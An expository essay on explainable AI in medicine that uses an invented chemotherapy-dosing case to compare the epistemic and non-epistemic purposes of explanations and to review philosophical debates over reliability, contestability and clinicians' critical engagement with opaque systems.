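# What AI explanations do besides justify belief: questioning, emotional preparation, checking values and teamwork

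## What can an AI explanation do besides justify a belief?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The usual purpose of an explanation is epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge and belief. For example, a doctor who receives a diagnosis from software wants good grounds for believing it. Explanations may also help a user question a system, prepare a patient for a hard treatment, show whose priorities a recommendation follows, or help a person and a system work well together. Much of the writing on these other uses concerns medicine.

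An invented case from cancer care shows how the purposes differ. A 74-year-old woman is about to start chemotherapy for bowel cancer. Because of her age, her oncologist plans to give four fifths of the standard dose. The hospital's AI system recommends the full dose. In trials, patients who received the doses it recommended did better than patients whose doctors chose alone. But nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can follow how it gets from a patient's records to a dose.

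The oncologist asks why because she wants to know whether the system used last week's blood test, which showed the patient's kidneys working less well, and whether she should give up her own plan. The patient also asks why. She has heard that the drug can leave the fingers numb, and she spends most of her days sewing, so she wants to know what the full dose will do to her and whether the added risk makes sense given how she lives. A chart of the blood values that led the system to a higher dose might answer the oncologist's question but not the patient's.

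Part of the difference lies in what each of them compares the dose with. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation from philosophy and psychology, reports that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. The oncologist is comparing the full dose with the reduced one, while the patient may be comparing it with no chemotherapy at all. "The cancer has reached the lymph nodes" could explain why she needs the drug, but it does not explain why she should get the full dose rather than four fifths of it. *Explainable Medical AI* makes a related distinction between how-explanations and why-explanations, and finds that technical writers have given far more attention to how a system works than to why it recommends, say, a particular drug dosage.

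### Opaque systems and the ways of explaining them

An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can inspect its code. Secrecy can add to the problem, but size and complexity are enough to make a system opaque. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) point out in *Explanatory pragmatism* that a deep neural network may combine hundreds or thousands of variables in such a way that there is no simple rule for whether raising one of them will raise or lower the output. In the dosing system, the same blood value might raise the dose for one patient and lower it for another.

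One remedy is to avoid opacity from the start by using interpretable AI, which *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes as AI under constraints that keep it easy for a human to understand. It expresses doubt that generative systems can meet these constraints. An interpretable dosing model might be a short formula that adds to the dose for body size and subtracts from it for age and weak kidneys. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a real example, a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries at a military hospital in Beijing will recover consciousness within twelve months. The model is a linear function of nine inputs and reached 88 percent accuracy on validation data that included patients from another hospital.

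If a system stays opaque, its output has to be explained afterwards. This is called a post hoc explanation, and either a separate method or the system itself can produce it. Many post hoc explanations are feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a well-known method for producing them. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) describes how LIME approximates the complex model with a simpler one, such as a linear function, in the region around a single prediction. For the chemotherapy patient, LIME would create many slightly altered versions of her data, record the dose the system gives for each, and fit a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the scores. They hold for patients who closely resemble her but may be wrong for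 anyone else.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Buchholz gives the standard example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The oncologist might learn that the system would have recommended four fifths of the dose if the patient's kidney function had been a third lower. Finding this out requires only trying other inputs, not looking inside the system.

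Software can also write out reasons in sentences. Buchholz describes an image classifier for birds with a companion program that explains the label "Western Grebe" by citing the bird's long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye. The program picks features visible in the photograph that distinguish the species, and does not report the classifier's internal states. A large language model can now write several fluent paragraphs defending a chemotherapy dose. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) warns that such explanations may be inaccurate, and treats whether an explanation makes sense to the user and whether it is factually correct as separate criteria. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and fluency is not evidence of faithfulness.

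### Epistemic and non-epistemic functions

A belief is justified when it has good grounds; a lucky guess that the full dose is right would be true but unjustified. According to *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), the current approach is to justify belief in an algorithm's output by showing how its functions and variables produce that output. Durán himself defends a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

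An epistemic function of an explanation is a use that succeeds when someone gains knowledge, understanding or a justified belief. A non-epistemic function succeeds when something else comes about, even if beliefs are a means to it. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what would count as failure. Suppose a long talk meant to prepare a patient for chemotherapy leaves her able to recite every side effect and its likelihood, but so frightened that she cancels the treatment she had wanted. The talk informed her very well but failed badly at preparing her for treatment.

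Buchholz makes nearly the same distinction. His "non-epistemic ends" include trust in a system and the ability to contest its decisions. In his account, one must settle what needs explaining, to whom and for what goal before choosing a method of explanation, because a method that suits one goal can fail another. In the loan example, knowing that an income of £45,000 would have changed the result may help the applicant contest the refusal. It is a less reliable guide to getting a loan next year, because it describes how the model treats its inputs and may misrepresent how things cause one another in the world. Similarly, learning that a lighter patient would have received a smaller dose gives the woman no reason to lose weight.

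Four non-epistemic functions matter most here. The first is questioning, since a bare number gives the oncologist little to argue with. *Critical Engagement* claims that transparency can help doctors and other medical staff engage critically with AI, which means weighing the reasons behind a recommendation and keeping or changing their own judgment accordingly. If attribution scores show that last week's kidney result carried no weight, the oncologist has a reason to keep to her reduced dose. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, mention a worse discovery, in which a map of the image regions that mattered to a cancer diagnosis can highlight the name of the hospital printed on the scan. Explanations can also help the people affected by a decision to question it. Contestability is their ability to challenge the decision effectively, and *Counterfactual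 Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes it from justifying the use of a model and from recourse, which is about getting a different result in future.

Emotional preparation means helping a person expect and cope with what a diagnosis or treatment may bring. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, quotes the claims that a physician who can explain a diagnosis can stave off denial, and that a patient who learns how doctors reached an upsetting diagnosis may keep some personal dignity. The quoted passage offers no measurements to support these arguments. For the woman facing the full dose, preparation would include hearing when numbness might begin, whether it is likely to fade and whom to ring if it gets worse. Most of that is information about the drug, which her doctor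 could give without knowing anything about the software.

The patient may also want to know whose priorities the recommendation follows. Value alignment with the user is the fit between the priorities built into a recommendation and those of the person it is for. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a medical decision is justifiable to a patient only if it is compatible with her values and preferences and she can see that it is. A dosing system built to maximise survival would recommend a dose that causes numb fingers if it added a few months of life. The patient might refuse that trade-off, but she couldn't tell from the number alone that the recommendation involves one.

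Explanations meant to support teamwork should be judged by how well the oncologist and the system do together over many patients. A good one leads the oncologist to overrule the system when it is wrong and not otherwise. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that collaboration between people and AI systems requires a shared understanding of goals, actions and constraints, and that explanations should support that understanding. If an explanation supplies information nobody wanted, users may ignore it and follow the system blindly, or ask for so much clarification that the task suffers.

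Justifying a belief is difficult to separate from these other uses. Questioning works partly by changing what the oncologist believes about the basis of the recommendation, and teamwork partly by changing what she believes about when to rely on it. Even the condition that Muralidharan and colleagues set is partly epistemic, since the patient must be able to *see* that the decision fits her values. Buchholz concludes that explainable AI is fundamentally epistemic because, whatever its further goal, it pursues that goal by helping someone understand something.

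He may well be right about the mechanism, but the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic functions is about goals. It is useful because the goal determines what to measure. A quiz can test whether the oncologist understood the attribution scores, but a doctor could pass it and still approve every dose the system recommends. Only her decisions can show whether she catches the system's mistakes.

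### Explanations for a purpose and an audience

Nyrup and Robinson offer the most developed account of how explanations depend on purposes. They treat an explanation as an act of communication that gives an audience some understanding, which they take to be the ability to draw relevant inferences. On this view, someone who has memorised facts about computers but cannot work out why one has stopped working does not understand computers. They define explainability relative to an explainer, an audience and a conversational context. A phenomenon is explainable to the extent that the explainer can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences about it that the purposes at stake in that context require. Whether a system is explainable therefore has no definite answer until an audience and a purpose are specified.

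Their discussion of the Beijing model shows why this matters. The model has nine inputs and a simple formula, so it is about as easy to inspect as a medical AI system gets. Nyrup and Robinson judge it highly explainable for neuroscientists who want to build on the result, because its inputs are brain areas and clinical facts that the field already works with. They judge it less explainable for a physician deciding whether to use it at a new hospital with a different population. One of its main predictors is activity in a particular brain network, which can be altered by depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty, among other things. Nobody knows enough about these influences to be sure that the model will predict accurately elsewhere. And if the model and a blood test disagree about a patient, a doctor cannot weigh them properly without knowing whether both track the same biological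 process. In both situations the missing knowledge is about the brain, and disclosing more about the model would not supply it.

The purpose of an explanation does not have to be scientific. Nyrup and Robinson imagine that a system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives ask why. If the only aim is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true, and they believe in astrology, then an account of the position of the stars would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this consequence but deny that it is a serious problem, because coherence is rarely the only aim and giving relatives nothing but a coherent story is paternalistic and potentially manipulative. They allow that, for a terminally ill patient, a meaningful account of the end of life might take priority over an accurate one. Anyone who objects must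 then argue about which purposes doctors ought to serve, which is more useful than arguing about the word "explanation".

Nyrup and Robinson's framework also leaves open who sets the purpose of an explanation. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) starts from the audience, and says that a person who asks for an explanation has an epistemic need or longing. Nyrup and Robinson start from what the people discussing the case think the audience should be able to do. These approaches can lead to different conclusions when a patient would rather not hear about numb fingers. She has no longing for the information, but her oncologist can still hold that she needs it to consent.

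Others reach similar conclusions by sorting explanations by user. Gilpin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to hear that it was protecting a life, and a court wants to establish who must pay for the wall. An answer that satisfies one is of no use to the others. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, adds that different types of explanation need different standards of success, and proposes judging each by whether it helps someone make the change they want. An account of a network's inner mechanism may help an engineer repair it, but justifying its use in a hospital takes an explanation that places the model in its social setting.

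### What people do with explanations in everyday life

People used explanations for many purposes long before AI existed. Miller considers learning the primary one. Drawing on the psychologist Bertram Malle, he adds that people also ask for explanations to manage their social interactions, by creating shared meaning, changing what others believe or feel, and influencing what they do. Other psychologists Miller cites include persuasion and assigning blame among the purposes. *Motivated explanation* describes an excuse as an explanation that shifts responsibility elsewhere, as when someone who has offended others blames a stressful day.

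People who ask for an explanation may want something other than causes. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of a child who throws a rock at a window. A parent who demands an explanation wants to hear why the child thought it was acceptable, not how the child bent down and moved an arm. The chemotherapy patient may want something similar when she asks why she should have the full dose.

Poor explanations can be socially useful too. *Stranger than Fiction* argues that when people give ill-grounded reasons for their choices, they at least open a conversation in which others can respond and correct them. A chart of attribution scores does not provide such a conversation, so it lacks this benefit.

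The social uses of explanation also carry a risk, because the explainer and the listener may want different things. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of symptom-checker apps, acknowledges this conflict. The app's explanation is meant to create enough trust that people follow its advice on where to seek care, which reduces the burden on the health system, while users want to know what is causing their symptoms. Miller accepts that if the aim is trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause. A hospital that wanted patients to accept the recommended doses without question would be tempted to give such explanations. Patients' satisfaction would not prove that it had resisted, since Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding that people are content with empty information as long as it has the form of an explanation. Nyrup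 and Robinson call such misleading uses parasitic because they depend on the general expectation that explanations improve understanding, much as lying depends on the expectation that people mean to tell the truth.

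## Why explain a system that is already known to be reliable?

The dosing system in the cancer example did well in trials, and several philosophers hold that a record of this kind is all a doctor needs. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using the output of a black box (an opaque system) if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. The rival Explanation View also requires a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced that output.

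### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, an ethicist, argued in 2019 for putting accuracy before explanation by comparing AI systems with common drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, treats this as an argument by analogy. Doctors act responsibly when they prescribe a drug that nobody can explain, as long as randomised trials show that it helps. Trials can likewise measure the results of an opaque AI system, so hospitals should choose AI systems by how well they perform rather than by how well anyone understands them.

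London adds that plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes a similar position and compares AI to a hammer, since people ask whether someone using a hammer did a good job, not how the hammer works.

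Buijsman argues that the analogy is weak because aspirin is a treatment, whereas an AI system helps to choose treatments. A doctor who has no idea how lithium works can still justify prescribing it by citing the patient's symptoms, her experience with similar patients and the results of trials, and other doctors can check whether those are good reasons. The oncologist can likewise defend her reduced dose by citing the patient's age and kidneys. But if she switches to the full dose because the system recommended it, she can only say that the system is usually right. Buijsman also draws the opposite lesson from the history London cites. If doctors harmed patients by choosing treatments for bad reasons, that seems to favour knowing the reasons behind a decision.

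Still, "it is usually right" is a reason, much like the reason for prescribing lithium. Buijsman accepts that people may trust their doctors because of their record of good decisions, not because they can explain those decisions. His reply shows that choosing a treatment differs from the treatment itself, but it leaves open whether a good record is enough to justify believing what a system recommends.

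### Reliability as a ground for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a system's reliability is enough to justify believing its results. Their theory, computational reliabilism, applies reliabilism to computer systems, and their main example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If such a system gives trustworthy results most of the time, medical staff are justified in believing that its dose is right, even if no one can follow the calculation.

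A run of good results might be luck, so the theory has to separate luck from reliability. It does this by comparing two probabilities. One is the probability that the next results will be trustworthy if the system is reliable. The other is the probability that they will be trustworthy if an unreliable process produced the earlier good results by chance. The first probability is higher, so a doctor needs evidence that she is dealing with a reliable system. Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations:

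- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it
- the history of successful and failed implementations
- the judgment of experts

They give expert judgment the most weight in medicine, partly because a system's reliability varies from place to place. The reliability of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments, differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

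Reliability is an average, but the oncologist is treating one patient. A system that picks the best dose for 95 percent of all patients might do so for 98 percent of those with healthy kidneys but only 68 percent of the tenth whose kidneys work poorly. A reliabilist can respond by measuring reliability separately for patients with weak kidneys, or by using software that flags unusual cases. But separate measurement works only if someone thinks of the right group and can find enough patients in it. Buijsman points out that flagging an unusual case does not show whether the system handled it sensibly. An explanation might, for example by showing that the kidney result did not affect the dose. He suspects, though, that whether people catch more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question.

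Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot deliver what their supporters want, because the tools move the problem of opacity elsewhere without solving it. This is the regress argument. Suppose the hospital buys a second program to show how the dosing system works, and the program produces a chart. The oncologist now believes that the chart represents what happened inside the dosing system, but the chart cannot justify that belief, because the program might have ignored relevant variables or grouped the data misleadingly. Unless she can see how the second program works, she has exchanged one opaque process for another. A third program that explained the second would raise the same doubt, and so would every program after it.

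Buijsman notes that most explanation tools do not use machine learning and that people can follow how they work, which avoids the regress that would arise if every tool were itself a black box. Their explanations may still be unfaithful to the system, but people can sometimes check this directly. An engineer can test a counterfactual explanation, without needing a further explanation, by entering the altered kidney value and seeing which dose comes out. Linear approximations such as LIME are harder to check. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most, correctly show where the system was sensitive but not why. If a map highlights a shovel, the system may have responded to its shape, its colour or some more complicated combination.

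Reliabilists have a further reason not to rely on the regress argument. If testing is enough to justify belief in the dosing system's outputs without transparency, it should also be enough to justify belief in the charts of an explanation program that has passed comparable tests. An explanation also doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* maintains that even approximations can improve users' working understanding of a black box and help clinicians justify decisions they made with it.

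Durán and Jongsma are less hostile to transparency than the regress argument suggests. Later in the same article, they propose it as an additional sign of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. Their critics seem to have questioned how the theory relates to transparency, since *Response to our reviewers* lists its merits as an alternative to transparency among the most prominent worries.

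### The Catch-22

Scott Robbins, whose argument Buijsman also discusses, thinks that explanations are owed for decisions, not for systems as such. Nobody needs to know why AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a particular move, because a bad move harms no one. A wrong medical diagnosis can harm someone, but Robbins sees a Catch-22 in explaining diagnoses. An explanation helps a doctor control a system only if she knows which considerations are acceptable grounds for the decision. But if people know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program with transparent rules, so explanations are useful only where opaque machine learning systems are unnecessary.

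The argument fails because people can judge reasons that they could not write down as rules. Buijsman's examples are recognising cats and judging whether someone drives well. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but nobody has managed to state rules that pick out all cats and nothing else, which is why engineers turned to machine learning. Similarly, a radiologist who learns that a cancer diagnosis depended on the hospital's name in the corner of the scan knows at once that this is a bad reason, even without a complete set of rules for diagnosing cancer.

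Robbins's argument still partly holds when nobody knows what would count as a good reason. If the dosing system relied heavily on a protein that no study had connected with chemotherapy, the oncologist could not tell from an explanation whether the system had discovered something new or picked up a chance pattern in the data. She would need further research on the protein.

### Krishnan's list of purposes

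Maya Krishnan makes the broadest argument, which Buijsman also sets out. She considers the purposes people want explanations for and argues that something else would serve each one. For the first purpose, justifying belief, she gives the reliabilist answer that a system's reliability is enough.

Another purpose of explanations is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan argues that a hospital can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups and examining the system's training data. If the dosing system undertreated older women, the records of who received which dose would show it. She regards interpretability as "one tool among many which may prove useful against discrimination". Buijsman largely agrees, but adds that outcome statistics may miss some problems in practice and that explanations might make the search more effective.

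Krishnan's third purpose is to combine a system's output with other evidence, especially when the two conflict. She thinks this only requires knowing which features of a case the system tracks. If the oncologist and the system agree on a dose but rely on different features, each independently supports the other. If they rely on the same features, their agreement is some evidence that the oncologist weighs those features well, but not fully independent evidence that the dose is right.

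Knowing which features the system considered helps more when the oncologist agrees with it than when they disagree. Suppose both consider age, weight and kidney function, but the oncologist chooses four fifths of the dose and the system recommends the full dose. A list of shared features does not show whether the oncologist or the system weighed them badly. Buijsman observes that two doctors who disagree in this way ask each other for their reasons and compare the arguments. He doubts that information about features can fully replace this exchange.

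Part of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Krishnan would test a system and examine its training data to find out which features it tracks. Such tests can produce something close to a feature attribution, which many researchers would call an explanation. She rejects the need to follow the steps of the calculation, so someone who wants only attribution scores may have little disagreement with her.

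### What follows if reliability justifies belief

None of these replies refutes reliabilism, and Buijsman says he has not made a positive case for requiring explanations. Even if the reliabilists are right and the oncologist is fully justified in believing the system's output without an explanation, she or others may still need one for other purposes.

Reliability makes explanations unnecessary only if they have no purpose apart from justifying belief, or if a reliable system meets all the other purposes without them. The first condition is false, since people also want explanations to challenge decisions, prepare for treatment or see whose priorities a recommendation follows. The second might be true, but it cannot be settled in general, so Krishnan is right to take the purposes separately and ask what each requires. Her list is incomplete even by her own account, since she allows that science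 may need interpretable systems to discover causes and that the public may refuse to accept opaque ones. Buijsman adds contestability, accountability, control and the repair of faulty models.

Examining the purposes one by one could also weaken the case for explanations. The patient who asks about numb fingers, for instance, needs information about the drug, and even a perfect account of the system's calculations would not provide it.

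### Believing an output and acting on it

A doctor who receives a recommendation has to decide whether she may believe it (epistemic justification) and whether she may act on it for this patient (normative justification). Durán and Jongsma draw this distinction and hold that doctors need a justified belief before they act, but that such a belief is not enough to justify acting.

They illustrate the gap with a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose it correctly reports a raised risk. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. The doctors may agree completely about the risk but disagree about whether it is worse to treat a baby who did not need it or to treat one too late.

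Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) open *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, their reply to Durán and Jongsma, with this same gap. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear black-box algorithms.

The gap is easy to miss when a system's output is itself a recommendation. The trials of the dosing system measured patients' outcomes, perhaps how long they lived, so they justify believing that the full dose will probably help this patient live longer. They do not justify believing that she should take it, because that depends on how she weighs some extra months against the loss of her sewing. Holm makes this point in terms of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. Its premises include the patient's values as well as the medical evidence, so no output, however accurate, can settle the decision by itself.

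Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, limits his argument to normative justification and does not claim that justified belief requires explanations. He interprets London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma as relying on the philosopher John Rawls's view that an imperfect procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough, although none of them puts it that way. Criminal trials sometimes convict innocent people, but a verdict is justified if the court followed a procedure that usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. Similarly, a hospital may use an opaque system if it leads to good results often enough. In line with this view, London objects to less accurate systems because they leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for unnecessary tests.

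In his main objection, Buijsman accepts that results are what matter. In a hospital, a doctor usually decides whether to act on a system's output. If doctors ignore good recommendations and follow bad ones, even an accurate system may not improve results, and mistakes are harder to correct when nobody knows the reasoning behind them. So a hospital cannot justify using a system by its accuracy alone. Buijsman concedes that this objection would no longer apply if an opaque system led to better results despite these problems. Other objections would remain, since people may have a claim to some say in decisions about their lives even when it would not change the results. He proposes that hospitals still use opaque systems, but in roles where doctors can explain the final decision.

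Holm disagrees with Durán and Jongsma about what a patient needs in order to share in a decision. Holm discusses a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it expects this operation to work better than the alternatives. Holm concludes that when doctor and patient decide together, the doctor needs an explanation of the output. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors must be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but need not explain how the algorithm works. They would have the system rank suitable treatments, and either the system or the doctor provide information about risks and side effects. They argue that a lack of choice, not opacity, threatens the patient's autonomy.

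Their answer is convincing as long as ordinary medical evidence supports the ranking, because the doctor can then explain the case for the operation by describing the tumour and what happened to similar patients. But Holm has the better argument if the system favours the operation because of a pattern in the woman's records that no study has described. The doctor then has no such evidence to offer. She can either repeat that the system is usually right or try to find out what the pattern is.

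### Are human doctors any less opaque?

Anyone who asks for more than reliability from AI has to answer the charge of a double standard, because patients accept advice from doctors whose thinking nobody can inspect. London compares clinical judgment to the output of a neural network in the doctor's head, which other people often can't inspect. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who say that nobody can effectively inspect human decisions and see no reason to hold medical AI to a higher standard of transparency.

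Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, replies that a doctor is opaque in a different way, because a patient can question her. The patient can ask what the advice is based on, check whether the answers are consistent and reasonable, and find out what the doctor assumes about a good outcome. Funer thinks the last is particularly important because most clinical decisions involve values as well as facts about disease. Buijsman adds that people's explanations of their own decisions can be imperfect and still give others something to evaluate. He suspects that the practice of giving reasons exists because it improves important decisions. This is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence for it.

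One weakness of this reply is that a doctor may invent her reasons afterwards without noticing. The reply has also become harder to state since Funer wrote, because a large language model can answer follow-up questions about its own recommendation at any length. Answering questions therefore no longer distinguishes the doctor from the machine. The contrast has to rest on Funer's points about trust and responsibility, that a doctor can change her advice when a patient gives her a good reason to and that she is answerable for the advice she gives.

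## How do explanations help users question an AI system?

An oncologist who disagrees with the dosing system has to make up her mind before the patient receives the drug, but she can first repeat a test, look something up or ask a colleague. An explanation is useful to her at this stage if it helps her find out whether she or the system has made a mistake. Patients who want to challenge a decision afterwards have different needs.

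### What a reason adds to a recommendation

Suppose the screen shows only "full dose", while the oncologist had planned four fifths of that. She can check that the patient's records are correct and look up how often the system has been right, but she can't tell from the screen what might be wrong with her own plan.

Now suppose the screen adds that the patient's white blood cell count is normal. The oncologist can check whether this is still true, since the count might be a month old. If it is, she can ask whether it supports the full dose. A normal count suggests that the patient's bone marrow can cope with the drug, but it doesn't show how fast the patient's kidneys will clear the drug. The oncologist now knows what is missing from the case for the full dose, and can order a new kidney test before she decides.

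When people explain a judgment, they often give premises for it but leave at least one unstated. Berman (2026) found this pattern in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a study of conversations in which medical experts and laypeople explained judgments. "The full dose, because her blood count is normal" leaves out the premise that patients with normal counts tolerate the full dose. A listener who fills in that premise can also doubt it.

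Some explanations give users much less information. Berman describes a neural network that the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020. It predicts whether a newly registered jobseeker will find work within six months, and the service's software uses this prediction to recommend support. Caseworkers see a list of ten factors that influenced the result, such as the person's city and how long they have been unemployed, but not how each one affected it. One caseworker said that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale". Someone who reads "city of residence" on this list cannot tell whether living there raised or lowered the prediction, so she cannot judge whether it was a good reason.

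Berman developed a way to turn the workings of a simpler, interpretable kind of model into short arguments. In a design workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found the arguments informative and could interpret them correctly. This is encouraging, but users need to do more than understand an argument to question it.

### Critical engagement

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu give the fullest account of this kind of questioning in *Critical Engagement*. They compare it to friends arguing about films or politics, who give reasons for their opinions and examine each other's. Conversation helps, but someone can also think critically about the advice in a single letter. A system that gives its reasons once and cannot discuss them can therefore still support critical engagement.

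In their main example, a doctor intends to give a patient treatment X, but a transparent AI system recommends treatment Y. She looks at how the system reached its recommendation and learns that it relied partly on the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and finds that people of this ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a certain disease, which she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. Lim and his co-authors also imagine a doctor who notices that a powerful system has wrongly linked a condition with a patient's ethnicity.

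The explanation could be the same in both cases, namely that ethnicity contributed to the recommendation. It does not show the doctor whether ethnicity was a good reason. She has to find that out from medical research or what she already knows. The explanation helps by directing her to one of the many questions she could investigate.

If the system is a black box, the doctor must either keep to treatment X, against the advice of a source that may be right more often than she is, or switch to Y and give up her own judgment without learning what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think this threatens her integrity, and cite the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that people become alienated from their actions when they have to act against their convictions. She might also invent a reason for the recommendation, deceiving both herself and her patient.

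Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, whose work Lim and colleagues build on, compare an AI system to a colleague who gives a second opinion. They think that if the system contradicts the doctor, another practitioner must resolve the disagreement. They argue that users can treat the inner workings of an interpretable system as reasons. Without such reasons, a disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". If a hospital always sided with the system in disputes about doses, the oncologist would not learn whether she had underestimated what older patients can tolerate, and she would have the same disagreement over the next patient.

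Lim and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a black box would have worked just as well for the patient in the ethnicity example. The advantage of transparency there is that the doctor learns something she can use again. They mention an AI system that predicted outcomes for people in cardiac arrest treated with a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Its predictions turned out to depend partly on creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should get the treatment.

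Reasons can also help when the user agrees with the system. Lim and colleagues imagine a nurse who has a gut feeling that a patient with breathing trouble is going into cardiac arrest, but cannot say why. If the system makes the same prediction and shows the breathing pattern behind it, she has something to look for in future patients.

Critical engagement can also make decisions worse. Suppose a system is right about 95 of 100 patients. A doctor who always defers to it makes five mistakes. If reading its explanations leads her to catch three of those five but also to overrule four correct recommendations, she makes six. So whether questioning helps her current patients depends on how well she can tell good reasons from bad ones. Lim and colleagues expect critical engagement to improve this skill over time, but their examples do not show how much.

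### What has to be transparent, and to whom

Lim and colleagues define a system's decision-making as transparent to a practitioner if and only if some feature of the process makes it practical for her, given her resources, to know its "epistemically relevant elements". These include any information that could make a difference to her goals, such as meeting a patient's needs.

By this definition, a system that an AI engineer can understand may be opaque to the oncologist. Lim and colleagues conclude that systems should explain themselves in plain language, perhaps with the help of a large language model, and that medical staff should learn the basics of how AI works and how it fails.

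The definition also excludes many post hoc explanations. An explanation produced by a second model counts only if that model closely approximates how the first one works. Lim and colleagues leave open whether this is possible for any black box accurate enough to be worth using. If it isn't, their argument supports interpretable systems much more than it supports adding explanations to opaque ones.

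Lim and colleagues think transparency gives hospitals one reason to choose a system, which an opaque system's greater accuracy or efficiency might outweigh. They do not claim that transparency is necessary or that hospitals should always prefer it. In an emergency, the time that questioning takes might also outweigh its benefits. They cite a study of children in cardiac arrest outside hospital, in which each extra minute before an ambulance arrived reduced the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12 percent.

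Lim and colleagues consider the objection that a true explanation may be useless. In an example from Muralidharan and colleagues, a system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy to a patient called Hal, and gave heavy weight to his fondness for badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton might be a proxy for an active life, so Hal's doctor could use the explanation to start a conversation about how he lives and what he values. But she could have asked about that without the system, and Hal's answers would not show whether badminton was a good reason to recommend palliative care. Their other reply, that designers should make clear how relevant reasons enter into a recommendation, is more convincing. They cite an interpretable score for emergency patients as evidence that a system can be both intelligible and effective.

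### What users want to know

An explanation can also fail because it answers a question the user did not have. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a list of questions that users might ask, called the XAI Question Bank. They first worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer. This gave them six categories, and they added three more for questions about a system's data, output and performance. The table applies the nine categories to the dosing system.

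| Category | Example for the dosing system |
|---|---|
| Input | Which patients' records did the engineers use to train it? |
| Output | Is this dose for one round of treatment or for all of them? |
| Performance | How often does it recommend too high a dose? |
| How | What does it generally base its doses on? |
| Why | Why did it recommend the full dose for this patient? |
| Why not | Why didn't it recommend four fifths? |
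| What if | What would it recommend if she were ten years older? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for it to recommend four fifths? |
| How to still be this | How far could her kidney function fall before the dose changed? |

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, whose products included tools for doctors, supply-chain managers and salespeople. The designers listed questions that their users asked about the AI, and then discussed each of the nine categories. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted these categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 led the researchers to add a tenth category, which includes questions about how a system changes over time, what its terms mean and what results other people have had with it.

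Questions about why a system gave a particular output came up for every product, and the designers often gave them the highest priority. Users tended to ask these questions when a result surprised them. The existing methods were better at answering "why" than "why not". One designer complained that LIME might attribute a prediction of poor sales to a garment's boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

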